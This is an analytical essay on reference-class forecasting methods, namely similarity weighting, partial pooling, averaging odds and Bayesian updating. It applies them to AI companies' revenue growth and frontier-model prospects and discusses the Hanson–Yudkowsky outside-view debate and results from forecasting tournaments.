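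Published accounts disagree about the returns investors forecast. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports a median forecast of about 50 percent, more than double the return on the most similar investments. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) gives averages of almost 30 percent for the current deal and close to 20 percent for comparable ones, in a passage reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Michael Mauboussin*. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, citing a book by the journalist David Epstein, reports that investors forecast returns 50 percent higher for their own deals than for outside ones. That is consistent with 30 percent against 20. The 50 percent in *Bias Busters* may come from the same comparison, although that wouldn't explain "more than double".

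The accounts agree that the comparison lowered the forecasts. According to Mauboussin and colleagues, no investor rated their own deal below the comparable ones, and more than 80 percent of those who had rated it higher cut their forecast when given the chance. But the deals were still in progress, so it was too early to tell whether the lower forecasts were more accurate. Each investor had also chosen the two comparison deals from memory, and people tend to remember the most striking cases.

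The film study came closer to a real test because films soon have box-office results. Lovallo describes it in the McKinsey podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers built a class of 40 earlier films based on genre, actors and story line. Ordinary people, paid with a free movie ticket, saw a poster and a line or two of description and rated how similar each earlier film was to the new one. The researchers added these ratings to the variables that revenue models usually include, such as the budget and whether the film was an action film.

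Lovallo and his co-authors call this similarity-based forecasting. It differs from three other ways of using past cases.

| Method | Source of the cases | How they count |
|---|---|---|
| Single analogy | One case the forecaster remembers | It gets all the weight |
| Case-based decision theory | A handful from memory | By similarity |
| Reference-class forecasting | A large, unbiased class | Equally |
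| Similarity-based forecasting | A large, unbiased class | By similarity |

The simplest version is a weighted average. If past case *i* had outcome *y*ᵢ and a similarity rating *s*ᵢ, then

forecast = Σ *s*ᵢ*y*ᵢ ÷ Σ *s*ᵢ

Suppose three earlier films made $40 million, $100 million and $220 million, and viewers gave them similarity ratings of 1, 3 and 6. The plain average is $120 million, and the average weighted by similarity is $166 million.

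Weighting reduces the effective size of the class to (Σ *s*ᵢ)² ÷ Σ *s*ᵢ², the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. If ten of the 40 films had a rating of 5 and the other thirty a rating of 1, the class would have an effective size of about 23 films, which is still better than keeping only the ten most similar.

Lovallo and colleagues report that their method forecast revenue better than regression models. In the podcast, Lovallo puts its average error at 25 percent. A studio head told him that the studio's own forecasts were off by 100 percent on average and usually relied on one comparable film, never more than two. The gap between 25 and 100 doesn't reliably measure what the ratings added, since the 100 was an executive's guess about a different set of films. McKinsey Quarterly claims that the correct class can cut errors by 70 percent, but the starting error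 is uncertain there too. The studio head still turned the method down because he expected to be in the job for only a few years and didn't want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a related procedure on the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts listed analogous cases and rated how similar each one was, and an administrator turned the ratings into a forecast. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. Experts working unaided were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance.

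Experts have a harder time steering the result when they don't do the arithmetic themselves. Lovallo's advice that everyone agree on the cases before anyone sees the answer has the same purpose. This is hard to do with AI labs, because anyone who knows enough to rate how closely Anthropic resembles Safe Superintelligence also knows that Anthropic succeeded, and hiding the name would not help.

Similarity weights can also replace an all-or-nothing choice about whether to narrow a class. About 60 percent of mergers have failed to create value for the buyer, according to Mauboussin and colleagues, but deals paid for in cash do better than deals paid for in shares. Someone assessing a cash deal could discard all the share deals. *Pattern Recognition* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2023) suggests weighting the cases in the class differently, so that share deals would count for less but still be included.

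### A separate class for each company

Similarity can also decide which cases enter the class at all. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, tested this on 21,808 US companies, using records from 1950 to 2019. They built a new class for every forecast:

1. Pick one variable, such as operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of sales.
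2. Rank earlier records of all companies by that variable.
3. Take the records closest to the company in question, half from just above it and half from just below. The class holds 1, 2.5 or 5 percent of the available records.
4. Use the later sales growth of those companies as the forecast distribution.

A company near the edge of a fixed size band may resemble companies in the next band more than most companies in its own. Centering the class on the company's own size avoids this problem.

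To score a variable, Theising and colleagues checked where each company's actual growth fell within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are right, 10 percent of companies should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, half below its median, and so on. The table shows the average gap between the expected and actual shares, in percentage points, over nine such percentiles. Each row gives the best result the researchers report for that kind of class.

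| Basis for the class | One year ahead | Five years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in operating margin over the past six or ten years | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Operating margin | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| Size, in fixed bands of sales | 0.57 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Broad industry group | 0.73 | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Narrow industry group | 1.04 | 2.42 | 3.18 |

Reference classes based on changes in margin had less than a third of the error of fixed size bands at one year, and about a fifth at five years. Mauboussin and Callahan placed OpenAI in a size band of this kind. Theising and his co-authors suggest that a rising margin summarizes a lot of information about a company's competitive position. Size may be a weak guide because of Gibrat's law, the old finding that a company's growth rate does not depend on its size.

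Industry did worst in this table, and narrower industry groups did worse than broader ones. Readers who wanted OpenAI compared only with technology companies were therefore asking for a kind of class that had performed poorly. But these results cover ordinary growth, and the argument about OpenAI was about the most extreme cases.

The researchers tried 336 combinations of variable, class size and number of past years, so some would have looked good by luck. Changes in margin took the top places at every horizon, so luck probably doesn't explain their results. *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* guards against luck more strictly. It matches each company to past companies with similar earnings histories and forecasts the median of what those companies earned next. The paper uses only data from 1979 to 1995 to set the length of the history and the number of matches, so later years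 could not influence the choice.

Forecasts can do well on the test by Theising and his co-authors if they are right on average across many companies, even when they are vague about each one. Their class for the manufacturer 3M had a standard deviation of almost 13 points for a single year's growth. For Amazon, 43 analysts making forecasts based on 2018 expected growth of 14 to 23 percent the next year, between the 77th and 88th percentiles of its class. The median company in that class grew 3.7 percent. Amazon then grew by about 20 percent, so moving the analysts' figures toward the class median would have made the forecast worse.

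None of this transfers directly to a neolab. Safe Superintelligence has no sales and so no margin, and none of the six labs has six years of accounts. But a forecaster can still use the finding that results depended heavily on which variable defined the class and very little on the size of the class, between 1 and 5 percent of the records.

### Pulling a small class toward a larger one

Partial pooling uses a narrow class and a broad one together. The forecaster adds *k* imaginary companies to the narrow class and assumes that they succeeded at the broad class's rate:

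pooled rate = (*k* × broad rate + successes) ÷ (*k* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of real companies in the narrow class. Suppose the broad rate is 10 percent and 3 of the 12 companies in the narrow class (25 percent) succeeded.

| *k* | Calculation | Pooled rate | Weight on the narrow class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.2 + 3) ÷ 14 | 23% | 86% |
| 10 | (1 + 3) ÷ 22 | 18% | 55% |
| 50 | (5 + 3) ÷ 62 | 13% | 19% |

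The last column is *n* ÷ (*k* + *n*), the weight the forecaster gives the narrow rate, with the remainder going to the broad rate. Mauboussin and colleagues use the same idea and call it a shrinkage factor. In their example, the average mutual fund returns 8 percent in a year and one fund returns 12 percent. Because luck decides most of a single year's result, they use a factor of 0.10 and estimate the manager's true level at 8 + 0.10 × (12 − 8), or 8.4 percent.

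For funds, the factor can come from data. The correlation between a fund's excess return in one period and the next is a good estimate of it. For a class of companies that each succeed or fail once, nothing repeats, so the forecaster needs another way to set *k*. A useful one is to ask how much the true rates of narrow classes like this one vary around the broad rate. If *p* is the broad rate and *τ* the standard deviation of the narrow classes' true rates, then under the usual statistical model

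*k* = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *τ*² − 1

If the broad rate is 10 percent, narrow classes typically differ from it by about 17 percentage points when *k* is 2, about 9 when *k* is 10, and about 4 when *k* is 50. These distances are usually easier to argue about than a number of imaginary companies.

Laplace smoothing, which gave a rate of 1 ÷ (*N* + 2) when no company had grown like OpenAI, is partial pooling with a broad rate of 50 percent and a *k* of 2. Fifty percent is a strange broad rate for something that has never happened. But a *k* of 2 adds only two imaginary cases, which hardly matter beside thousands of real ones, though they would matter a great deal in a class of six neolabs.

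The classic test of pooling used baseball data. In 1975 the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Pulling every player's average toward the group's average cut the total squared error by more than two thirds. Efron and Morris could use 18 separate records to estimate how far to pull the averages, whereas forecasters of AI labs have only a few overlapping classes and must mostly guess.

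### Averaging odds

Pooling suits a narrow class that sits inside a broad one. When two classes overlap, as Venn's Englishmen and consumptives did, neither is the natural one to pull toward the other. The forecaster can average their rates instead, and the usual method works with odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 0.25. For two classes with odds *o*₁ and *o*₂ and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that add up to 1,

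combined odds = *o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂

and the combined probability is those odds divided by one plus those odds.

The geometric mean of the odds can differ sharply from an ordinary average of the probabilities. If one class gives 1 percent and the other 50 percent, with equal weights, the ordinary average is 25.5 percent and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent. The ordinary average is correct if exactly one of the two classes is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. Averaging the odds makes more sense if both rates are rough estimates of the same probability, with errors as likely to double the odds as to halve them. Forecasters have to decide which of these describes their problem, and few state their choice.

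*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, for example, collects reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction. Its ordinary weighted average for a 50-year period is 3.75 percent. With the same classes and weights, its average of odds is 0.03 percent, more than a hundred times lower.

Freitas-Groff set the weights by judgment but followed some rules. All classes start with equal weight. If two classes are two approaches to the same estimate, they share the weight of one class. A class gets extra weight only if there is a strong intuitive case for it.

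If nothing in a class ever succeeded, its odds are zero, and averaging odds multiplies them, so the combined forecast is zero however small that class's weight. Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the lowest rate above zero. This is harmless in a study with many very small rates, but a neolab forecaster with three classes at 0, 20 and 29 percent would have to change the zero to 20 percent. Pooling each small class first is safer, because it turns zero successes into a low rate that still depends on how many companies failed.

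Different people will choose different classes and weights. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that everyone who takes the outside view seems to arrive at a different class and a different answer, a problem that *Model Combination and Adjustment* calls "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff accepts the objection but thinks the problem is limited. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number.

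### A worked forecast

The question is whether Safe Superintelligence will have a frontier model by June 2029, when it turns five. In December 2026 the lab is two and a half, and nothing public suggests that it has one yet, so the right comparison is with developers that also lacked one at that age. Of the fifteen developers, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI already had a frontier model by two and a half, and Inflection and Adept had already lost their leaders to larger companies. Of the remaining ten, Moonshot and OpenAI had one before they turned five.

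Two narrower classes seem relevant: developers that raised about a billion dollars without first reaching the frontier, and developers whose founders came from AI research at Google, Meta or OpenAI.

| Class | Companies | Reached the frontier by age five | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten developers | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Raised about $1 billion | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Founders from Google, Meta or OpenAI | 3 (Mistral, Cohere, Character.AI) | 0 | 0% |

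The next step is to pool each narrow class toward the 20 percent rate. A *k* of 10 implies that the true rates of such classes typically lie about 12 points from the broad rate, which seems reasonable for groups this different. The pooled rate for the well-funded developers is

(10 × 0.20 + 2) ÷ (10 + 7) = 23.5 percent

and the pooled rate for the researchers' companies is

(10 × 0.20 + 0) ÷ (10 + 3) = 15.4 percent

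The two pooled rates are 0.308 and 0.182 as odds. The classes overlap, since Mistral and Cohere belong to both, and neither is clearly the better match for a lab that has both the money and the founder. With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of 0.308 × 0.182, or 0.237, which is a probability of 19 percent. An ordinary average of the two rates gives 19.5 percent, so the averaging method hardly matters when the rates are this close.

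Each row below changes one choice and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| ***k*** | |
| *k* of 2 | 15% |
| *k* of 50 | 20% |
| **Weights** | |
| 80 percent of the weight on the well-funded class | 22% |
| 80 percent of the weight on the researchers' class | 17% |
| **Class** | |
| OpenAI joins the researchers' class | 22% |
| The three youngest companies treated as censored in the broad class | 23% |
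| Fifteen more failures in the broad class | 10% |
| No allowance for the lab's age | 30% |

Changing the classes moves the forecast by 20 points, while changing *k* from 2 to 50 and moving most of the weight from one class to the other each move it by 5.

The row for OpenAI is a fair alternative. OpenAI's founders included Sutskever, who had left Google to join it, although Sam Altman and Elon Musk were not researchers. Someone forecasting the fate of Sutskever's next company could easily include OpenAI instead of leaving it out.

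The broad rate rises from 20 to 25 percent if the three youngest companies (Mistral, Baichuan and 01.AI) are treated as censored using the Kaplan–Meier method.

Adding AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Reka and a dozen hypothetical labs that failed and were forgotten lowers the broad class's success rate to 8 percent. The forecast falls by almost half, although neither narrow class has changed.

The last row uses the full record of the fifteen developers, including those that succeeded early. The rates become 5 in 15 overall, 3 in 9 for the well-funded developers and 1 in 6 for companies founded by researchers from the leading labs. These classes are right for a lab that has just opened, but applying them to Safe Superintelligence counts the early successes of DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI in its favor, although it is already older than those companies were when they succeeded.

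The changes with the largest effects all alter the broad rate. With a *k* of 10, a class of seven companies gets 41 percent of the weight in its own pooled rate and a class of three gets 23 percent, so the broad rate gets most of the weight in both. Pooling protects a forecaster from reading too much into three companies, but it makes the forecast depend on an accurate count of failures in the larger class. That count is also less reliable than it looks, because the well-funded companies make up seven of the ten developers and include both successes, so pooling pulls their rate partly toward itself.

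FutureSearch's forecast for Safe Superintelligence implies a chance of a little under 30 percent by June 2029, if the probability rises linearly between the forecast's 10th percentile and its median. That is about ten percentage points above the worked forecast and close to the version that ignores the lab's age. Changing the reference class alone can move a forecast by more than ten points, so the gap is weak evidence that FutureSearch has overrated the lab.

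## When evidence about the company should outweigh its class

Similarity weights and pooling combine the records of other companies. They leave out most of what a forecaster knows about the company itself, such as OpenAI's latest sales or Safe Superintelligence's failure to release anything. Bayes' rule adds that evidence to a base rate, and its simplest form uses odds:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

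The prior odds come from the reference class. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the outcome will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the outcome won't. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however impressive it sounds.

### How much evidence a small base rate needs

OpenAI's original projection required sales to grow 108 percent a year for five years, which no company in Mauboussin and Callahan's class had managed. A prior of 0.05 percent lies between the two ceilings for the whole class, 0.016 and 0.13 percent. That prior equals odds of 1 to 1,999, so evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 2,000 to make the projection as likely as not.

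| Starting probability | Source | Ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016% | Ceiling from 18,897 observations | about 6,300 |
| 0.05% | Round figure used here | about 2,000 |
| 0.13% | Ceiling from 2,229 companies | about 740 |
| 7% | Ceiling from about 41 software companies | about 13 |
| 19% | Worked forecast of a frontier model from Safe Superintelligence by June 2029 | about 4 |

Most facts about a company are too weak to overcome a prior of 0.05 percent. In the study by Gompers and colleagues, founders with an earlier success had about 1.6 times the odds of first-time founders. A forecaster would need about sixteen independent facts of that strength to multiply the odds by 2,000, which would make them about even. Few companies offer that many independent facts, because a strong founder, a famous investor and a high valuation tend to come together.

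OpenAI's own growth is much better evidence. Its sales rose about 255 percent in 2025. If 80 percent of the companies that will average 108 percent growth a year over five years have a first year like that, compared with one in 200 of the companies that won't, the likelihood ratio would be 160, which would raise the probability from 0.05 percent to 7.4 percent. Reaching even odds would take another independent piece of evidence with a ratio of about 12. OpenAI's rising valuation isn't independent, since investors set it partly in response to the same sales.

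The reliability of a report limits its likelihood ratio. If a certain kind of news story has a 2 percent chance of appearing when the outcome isn't going to happen, its ratio can't exceed 50. Audited financial statements may be reliable enough to support a ratio in the thousands, but anonymous reports of a private company's run rate are not, as the confusion over whether OpenAI's was $50 billion or $70 billion showed.

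### Whether the class applies at all

So far the calculation has assumed that OpenAI belongs in the class. A forecaster who isn't sure of that can write

forecast = (1 − *d*) × base rate + *d* × *r*

where *d* is the chance that the class doesn't apply and *r* is the chance of success if it doesn't. With a 5 percent chance that the class doesn't apply, and a 30 percent chance of success in that event, the forecast is 1.5 percent, about 30 times the base rate. With a 20 percent chance that it doesn't apply, the forecast is 6 percent.

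| Chance that the class doesn't apply | Forecast if *r* is 10% | Forecast if *r* is 30% | Forecast if *r* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 6% | 10% |

Once a forecaster has 5 percent doubt, the exact base rate hardly matters. Cutting it from 0.05 to 0.005 percent would lower the forecast only from 1.55 to 1.50 percent. The long argument about how many standard deviations OpenAI's projection lies above the mean affects only the base rate, so it matters less than the values of *d* and *r*, which no database contains.

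Doubt about whether a class fits a company can also raise the forecast chance of closure. Only 2.3 percent of the unicorns of 2020 and 2021 had shut down by January 2025. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this rate doesn't apply to a neolab without revenue, and a 50 percent chance that the lab will close if the rate doesn't apply, the overall forecast should be about a 12 percent chance of closure.

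Evidence about the company changes *d* too. Suppose that a year like OpenAI's 2025 has a probability of one in 200 if the class applies and 40 percent if it doesn't. That ratio of 80 raises *d* from 5 to 81 percent. The 30 percent chance of success should rise as well, but even if it doesn't, the forecast goes from 1.5 to 24 percent. A forecaster who never doubted the class would have reached only 7.4 percent from the same year's sales.

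The same rule applies to bad news. If a stall like OpenAI's this autumn is three times as likely when the class applies, the doubt that it applies falls from 81 to 58 percent, and the forecast falls from 24 to about 18 percent.

### The dispute over unprecedented cases

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2005 about whether anyone can take an outside view of something that has never happened. They were discussing the arrival of very powerful AI, but the same difficulty arises with a company that is growing faster than any before it.

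In a 2005 mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky argued that reference class forecasting needs past cases that are close to independent draws from a single distribution. Kahneman's curriculum team had such cases, and nobody needed to debate which they were. If forecasters make up a class after hearing the question, the answer they expect will affect which cases they consider relevant.

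Hanson had proposed a class for this situation, made up of past predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented. Someone could count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky thought this class was biased from the start and asked why it was better than the class of predictions by people whose names end in N. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) answered that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict condition and had warned that people treat their own decisions as unique even when useful statistics exist. He argued that even a crude outside view usually beats the inside view, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition.

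Hanson's proposed class would be more useful for estimating *d* than for forecasting an event directly. A list of companies whose plans looked impossible by historical standards, and which of them succeeded, would show whether 5 percent is a reasonable amount of doubt. Whoever chose the companies would have to work from old documents without knowing the outcomes, or famous successes would dominate the list.

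Hanson (2008) then tried the method himself in *Outside View of Singularity*. He took four past transitions (the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry), each of which started a faster mode of growth, and concluded that another might be overdue and that the economy would then double in a week to a month. He also told readers to expect excuses for why the next transition would be an exception. His forecast was much stranger than most inside views of the economy, so the outside view isn't always the cautious choice. It also relied on four cases, fewer than the number of developers in the worked forecast for Safe Superintelligence.

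Kahneman and Lovallo conceded that the outside view "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events" (quoted in Hanson's *Beware the Inside View*, 2007). This is a serious limit in venture capital, where 6 percent of startups produced about half of the money returned to investors.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In it, Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep, and he dismisses every objection as an excuse for taking the inside view. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why life is more like sleep than like a candle that burns out. Phaecrinon says that two people who each think a different reference class is obviously right cannot settle their disagreement, whereas people who argue about causes can at least test their claims.

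Plato makes some good points, including that an outside view may be a poor estimate and still be the best one available. When Phaecrinon says that anyone could tell in advance that a textbook takes longer than Christmas shopping, Plato answers that Phaecrinon is using hindsight. Someone writing the first textbook might have expected it to go faster, with no crowds or traffic to cause delays.

Phaecrinon argues that the best method depends on the problem. Engineers can predict the behavior of a new bridge from its parts. Where many people have attempted the same task and tend to be too optimistic about it, past results predict better than plans. Both methods may be weak for a new and poorly understood process. Questions about neolabs include all three kinds of problem. Reflection AI's runway can be calculated from its cash and its rent, so a class of other startups adds little. Base rates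 work well for predicting whether ordinary startups will close. Frontier entry is the hardest to predict, because few labs have attempted it and the cost has since risen enormously.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky coined the phrase "reference class tennis" and described what a good class looks like. His example was a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They actually finished one day before it, as they said they usually had in the past. Past essays are a good reference class here because a new essay differs from them no more than they differ from one another. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had used the success of such studies to discourage further argument about a case that had no comparable set of past cases.

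In the discussion below the post, Hanson objected that he had given many other arguments and had never tried to end the debate. He thought inside and outside views differ by degree, according to how well tested their abstractions are. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and seeing how much one can learn from them about the new case.

The reference class for OpenAI is the five-year sales records of 2,229 American public companies, from steelmakers to software firms. These companies differ so much from one another that OpenAI doesn't stand out much among them. But the records don't account for how fast each company was growing when it entered the class. OpenAI's sales were reportedly $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye, so they had risen about 130-fold in two years by the time they reached $3.7 billion. That rise alone gave a forecaster in 2024 good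 reason to doubt the class, even without knowing about OpenAI's later growth.

Some of the disagreement is about what "outside view" means. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo listed things he had heard people call an outside view, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. He thought the other uses gained credibility from the scientific reputation of reference classes, and that people should name the method they are using. He still recommended reference classes, but wanted to reserve the term for large samples of close matches and call anything weaker an analogy. By that standard, FutureSearch's comparison of Discovery Loop with xAI, Moonshot and Safe Superintelligence is an analogy.

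A critical reviewer replied below his post that people misuse plenty of good words, including "truth", and that asking what a speaker means would be enough. Another reader kept the terms to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

Kokotajlo's complaint matters for OpenAI because two methods that are both called the outside view give very different forecasts of its growth. The record of other companies its size suggests about 7 percent a year, while its own record from the end of 2023 to August 2025 suggests 220 percent.

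### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence for Hanson's side comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events. The project randomly chose some volunteers for about an hour of training in reference classes, common biases and how to revise a belief. The trained forecasters were 6 to 12 percent more accurate than the others in each of the four years.

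The trained forecasters also recorded which parts of the training they had used. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, answers that cited comparison classes had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best group. The Brier score measures squared error, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a 71 percent probability would score about 0.17, and one who always gave it 64 percent would score about 0.26.

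This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because forecasters chose when to use a comparison class. They probably did so most often on questions that had an obvious one, and those may have been easier. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people's scores with others' on the same question, so easier questions are a less likely explanation. But the people who thought of comparison classes may have been better forecasters.

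Many of the questions concerned events that someone could have called unique, such as a country leaving the eurozone, so the results suggest that the method works for more than students' essays. They are weaker evidence about AI labs, because the events were at most a few years away, while all the median dates for frontier entry are more than four years away. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, had found in earlier work that experts' accuracy fell toward chance at about five years.

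Tetlock advises forecasters to start from the outside view, adjust it cautiously for the details of the case, and make many small updates with an occasional large one. The best forecasters did this, and Kahneman also expected people to adjust a baseline for what they know about the case.

### How AI revenue forecasts have scored

Forecasts of AI revenue are a harder test, because the companies have broken historical records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in tournaments like Tetlock's, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The total had reached $100 billion by July.

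| Forecast | Covers | Predicted run rate | Actual run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 421 people in an AI Digest survey | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027 scenario | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | about $130 billion by autumn |
| Todd's own median | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | about $130 billion by autumn for OpenAI and Anthropic |

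The autumn total adds Sacra's estimate for Anthropic to the reported figure for OpenAI, and Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners. Counting those sales the way OpenAI does would reduce the superforecasters' error, though it is unclear by how much. Todd's forecast is probably too high.

The AI Digest survey, which asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, provides the fullest account of why forecasters guessed low. Epoch AI read the 33 written explanations for the revenue forecasts and found that many respondents had extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the actual figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue with a full year's sales, but nine explanations clearly referred to the annualized figure and only two to the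 year's total.

The forecast would have been too low even with the correct starting figure. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but actual growth was about 4.8-fold. The 7 percent average of Mauboussin and Callahan's class would have given less than $7 billion, and even its fastest case, America Online at 103 percent, would have given $13 billion. The forecasters who extrapolated the labs' own trend were too low by almost half, but they still came much closer than they would have by using the record of other companies.

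Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not sceptical about AI. They underestimated some things, but they were close on several technical benchmarks and expected three times as much public concern about AI as surveys found.

Todd attributes his early errors partly to a compromise that resembles partial pooling. In early 2025 AI progress had sped up, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, but the compromise was sensible given what he knew, so the errors don't show that the method was wrong. He also thought in equal steps instead of equal multiples, which is an easy mistake to make when forecasting revenue. On an exponential path, going from $2 billion to $4 billion takes as long as going from $10 billion to $20 billion.

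*The Outside View isn't magic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes errors caused by an incomplete model, which shrink with experience, from systematic biases, which persist. The planning fallacy is a bias, and the outside view corrects it by making people's forecasts less optimistic. Lowering these revenue forecasts in the same way would have made them worse. Todd's forecasts improved after he fixed the errors he had found by the end of 2025, which suggests that the main problem was an incomplete model.

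Extrapolating a trend is limited by not knowing when it will end. You and Bye calculate that if the two leaders' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow well before then. They suggest that coding agents may have caused a temporary surge, as ChatGPT did in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before growing threefold in 2024. OpenAI's revenue departed from its earlier trend this autumn.

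### What two winners can show

The table of scores is weak evidence that base rates don't work for AI labs. It covers little besides OpenAI and Anthropic, which people discuss because they won. Its four rows also amount to one test, since the same boom in demand decided all of them.

To see what the two successes can establish, suppose that two of fifteen developers complete five years of growth like that in OpenAI's projection. Suppose also that a similar group of startups in each of 100 industries might have done the same, that people would have noticed whichever group did, and that the companies' fates are independent.

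| True chance for each company | Chance of two or more successes among fifteen | Chance of this in at least one of 100 industries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 62% |
| 5% | 17% | almost certain |
| 13% | 61% | almost certain |

Two winners would be strong evidence against a success rate of 0.05 percent, but they would not distinguish 1 percent from 13 percent once the forecaster allows for having picked the industry after seeing its winners. Even the evidence against 0.05 percent is weaker if both companies grew because of the same surge in demand. They are then closer to one success, and at a rate of 0.05 percent there is a 53 percent chance that at least one of the 100 industries produces a success.

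Kahneman made a similar point in McKinsey Quarterly. The outside view had predicted the curriculum team's delay almost exactly, but he called this accuracy "surely a fluke" and said it was no evidence for the method, which had to be justified on general grounds. By the same reasoning, a couple of large misses are poor evidence against it.

A base rate of two in fifteen already includes OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the thirteen other developers. A forecaster who starts with that rate and then raises the estimate for a neolab because of what OpenAI and Anthropic achieved counts them twice. Their success shows that customers will spend heavily on AI, which helps newcomers, but it also gives the leaders the money to stay ahead.

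### Evidence that could move a neolab's forecast

Forecasters usually lack strong evidence about a neolab. The worked forecast gave Safe Superintelligence a 19 percent chance of a frontier model by June 2029. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 would raise that to even odds. The company's $8 billion in funding can't provide much of that evidence, because one of the two reference classes behind the 19 percent already consists of developers that raised about a billion dollars.

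The lab's silence is weak evidence in the other direction, because it promised from the start not to publish early. If 85 percent of labs on course to succeed would have released nothing by now, compared with 95 percent of the rest, the forecast falls from 19 to 17 percent. Silence alone would justify the two-year shift in FutureSearch's median date for the lab only if successful labs were much more likely than others to publish early.

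A model released in 2027 that scored within ten points of the leaders would be more informative. If 60 percent of the labs that eventually succeed would have such a model by then, compared with 15 percent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the forecast rises to 48 percent. A secret model is harder to assess, because the first reports may come from investors or employees with shares in the company. If they would praise a mediocre model one time in five, the ratio is at most 5, and their praise alone can't raise the forecast above 54 percent.
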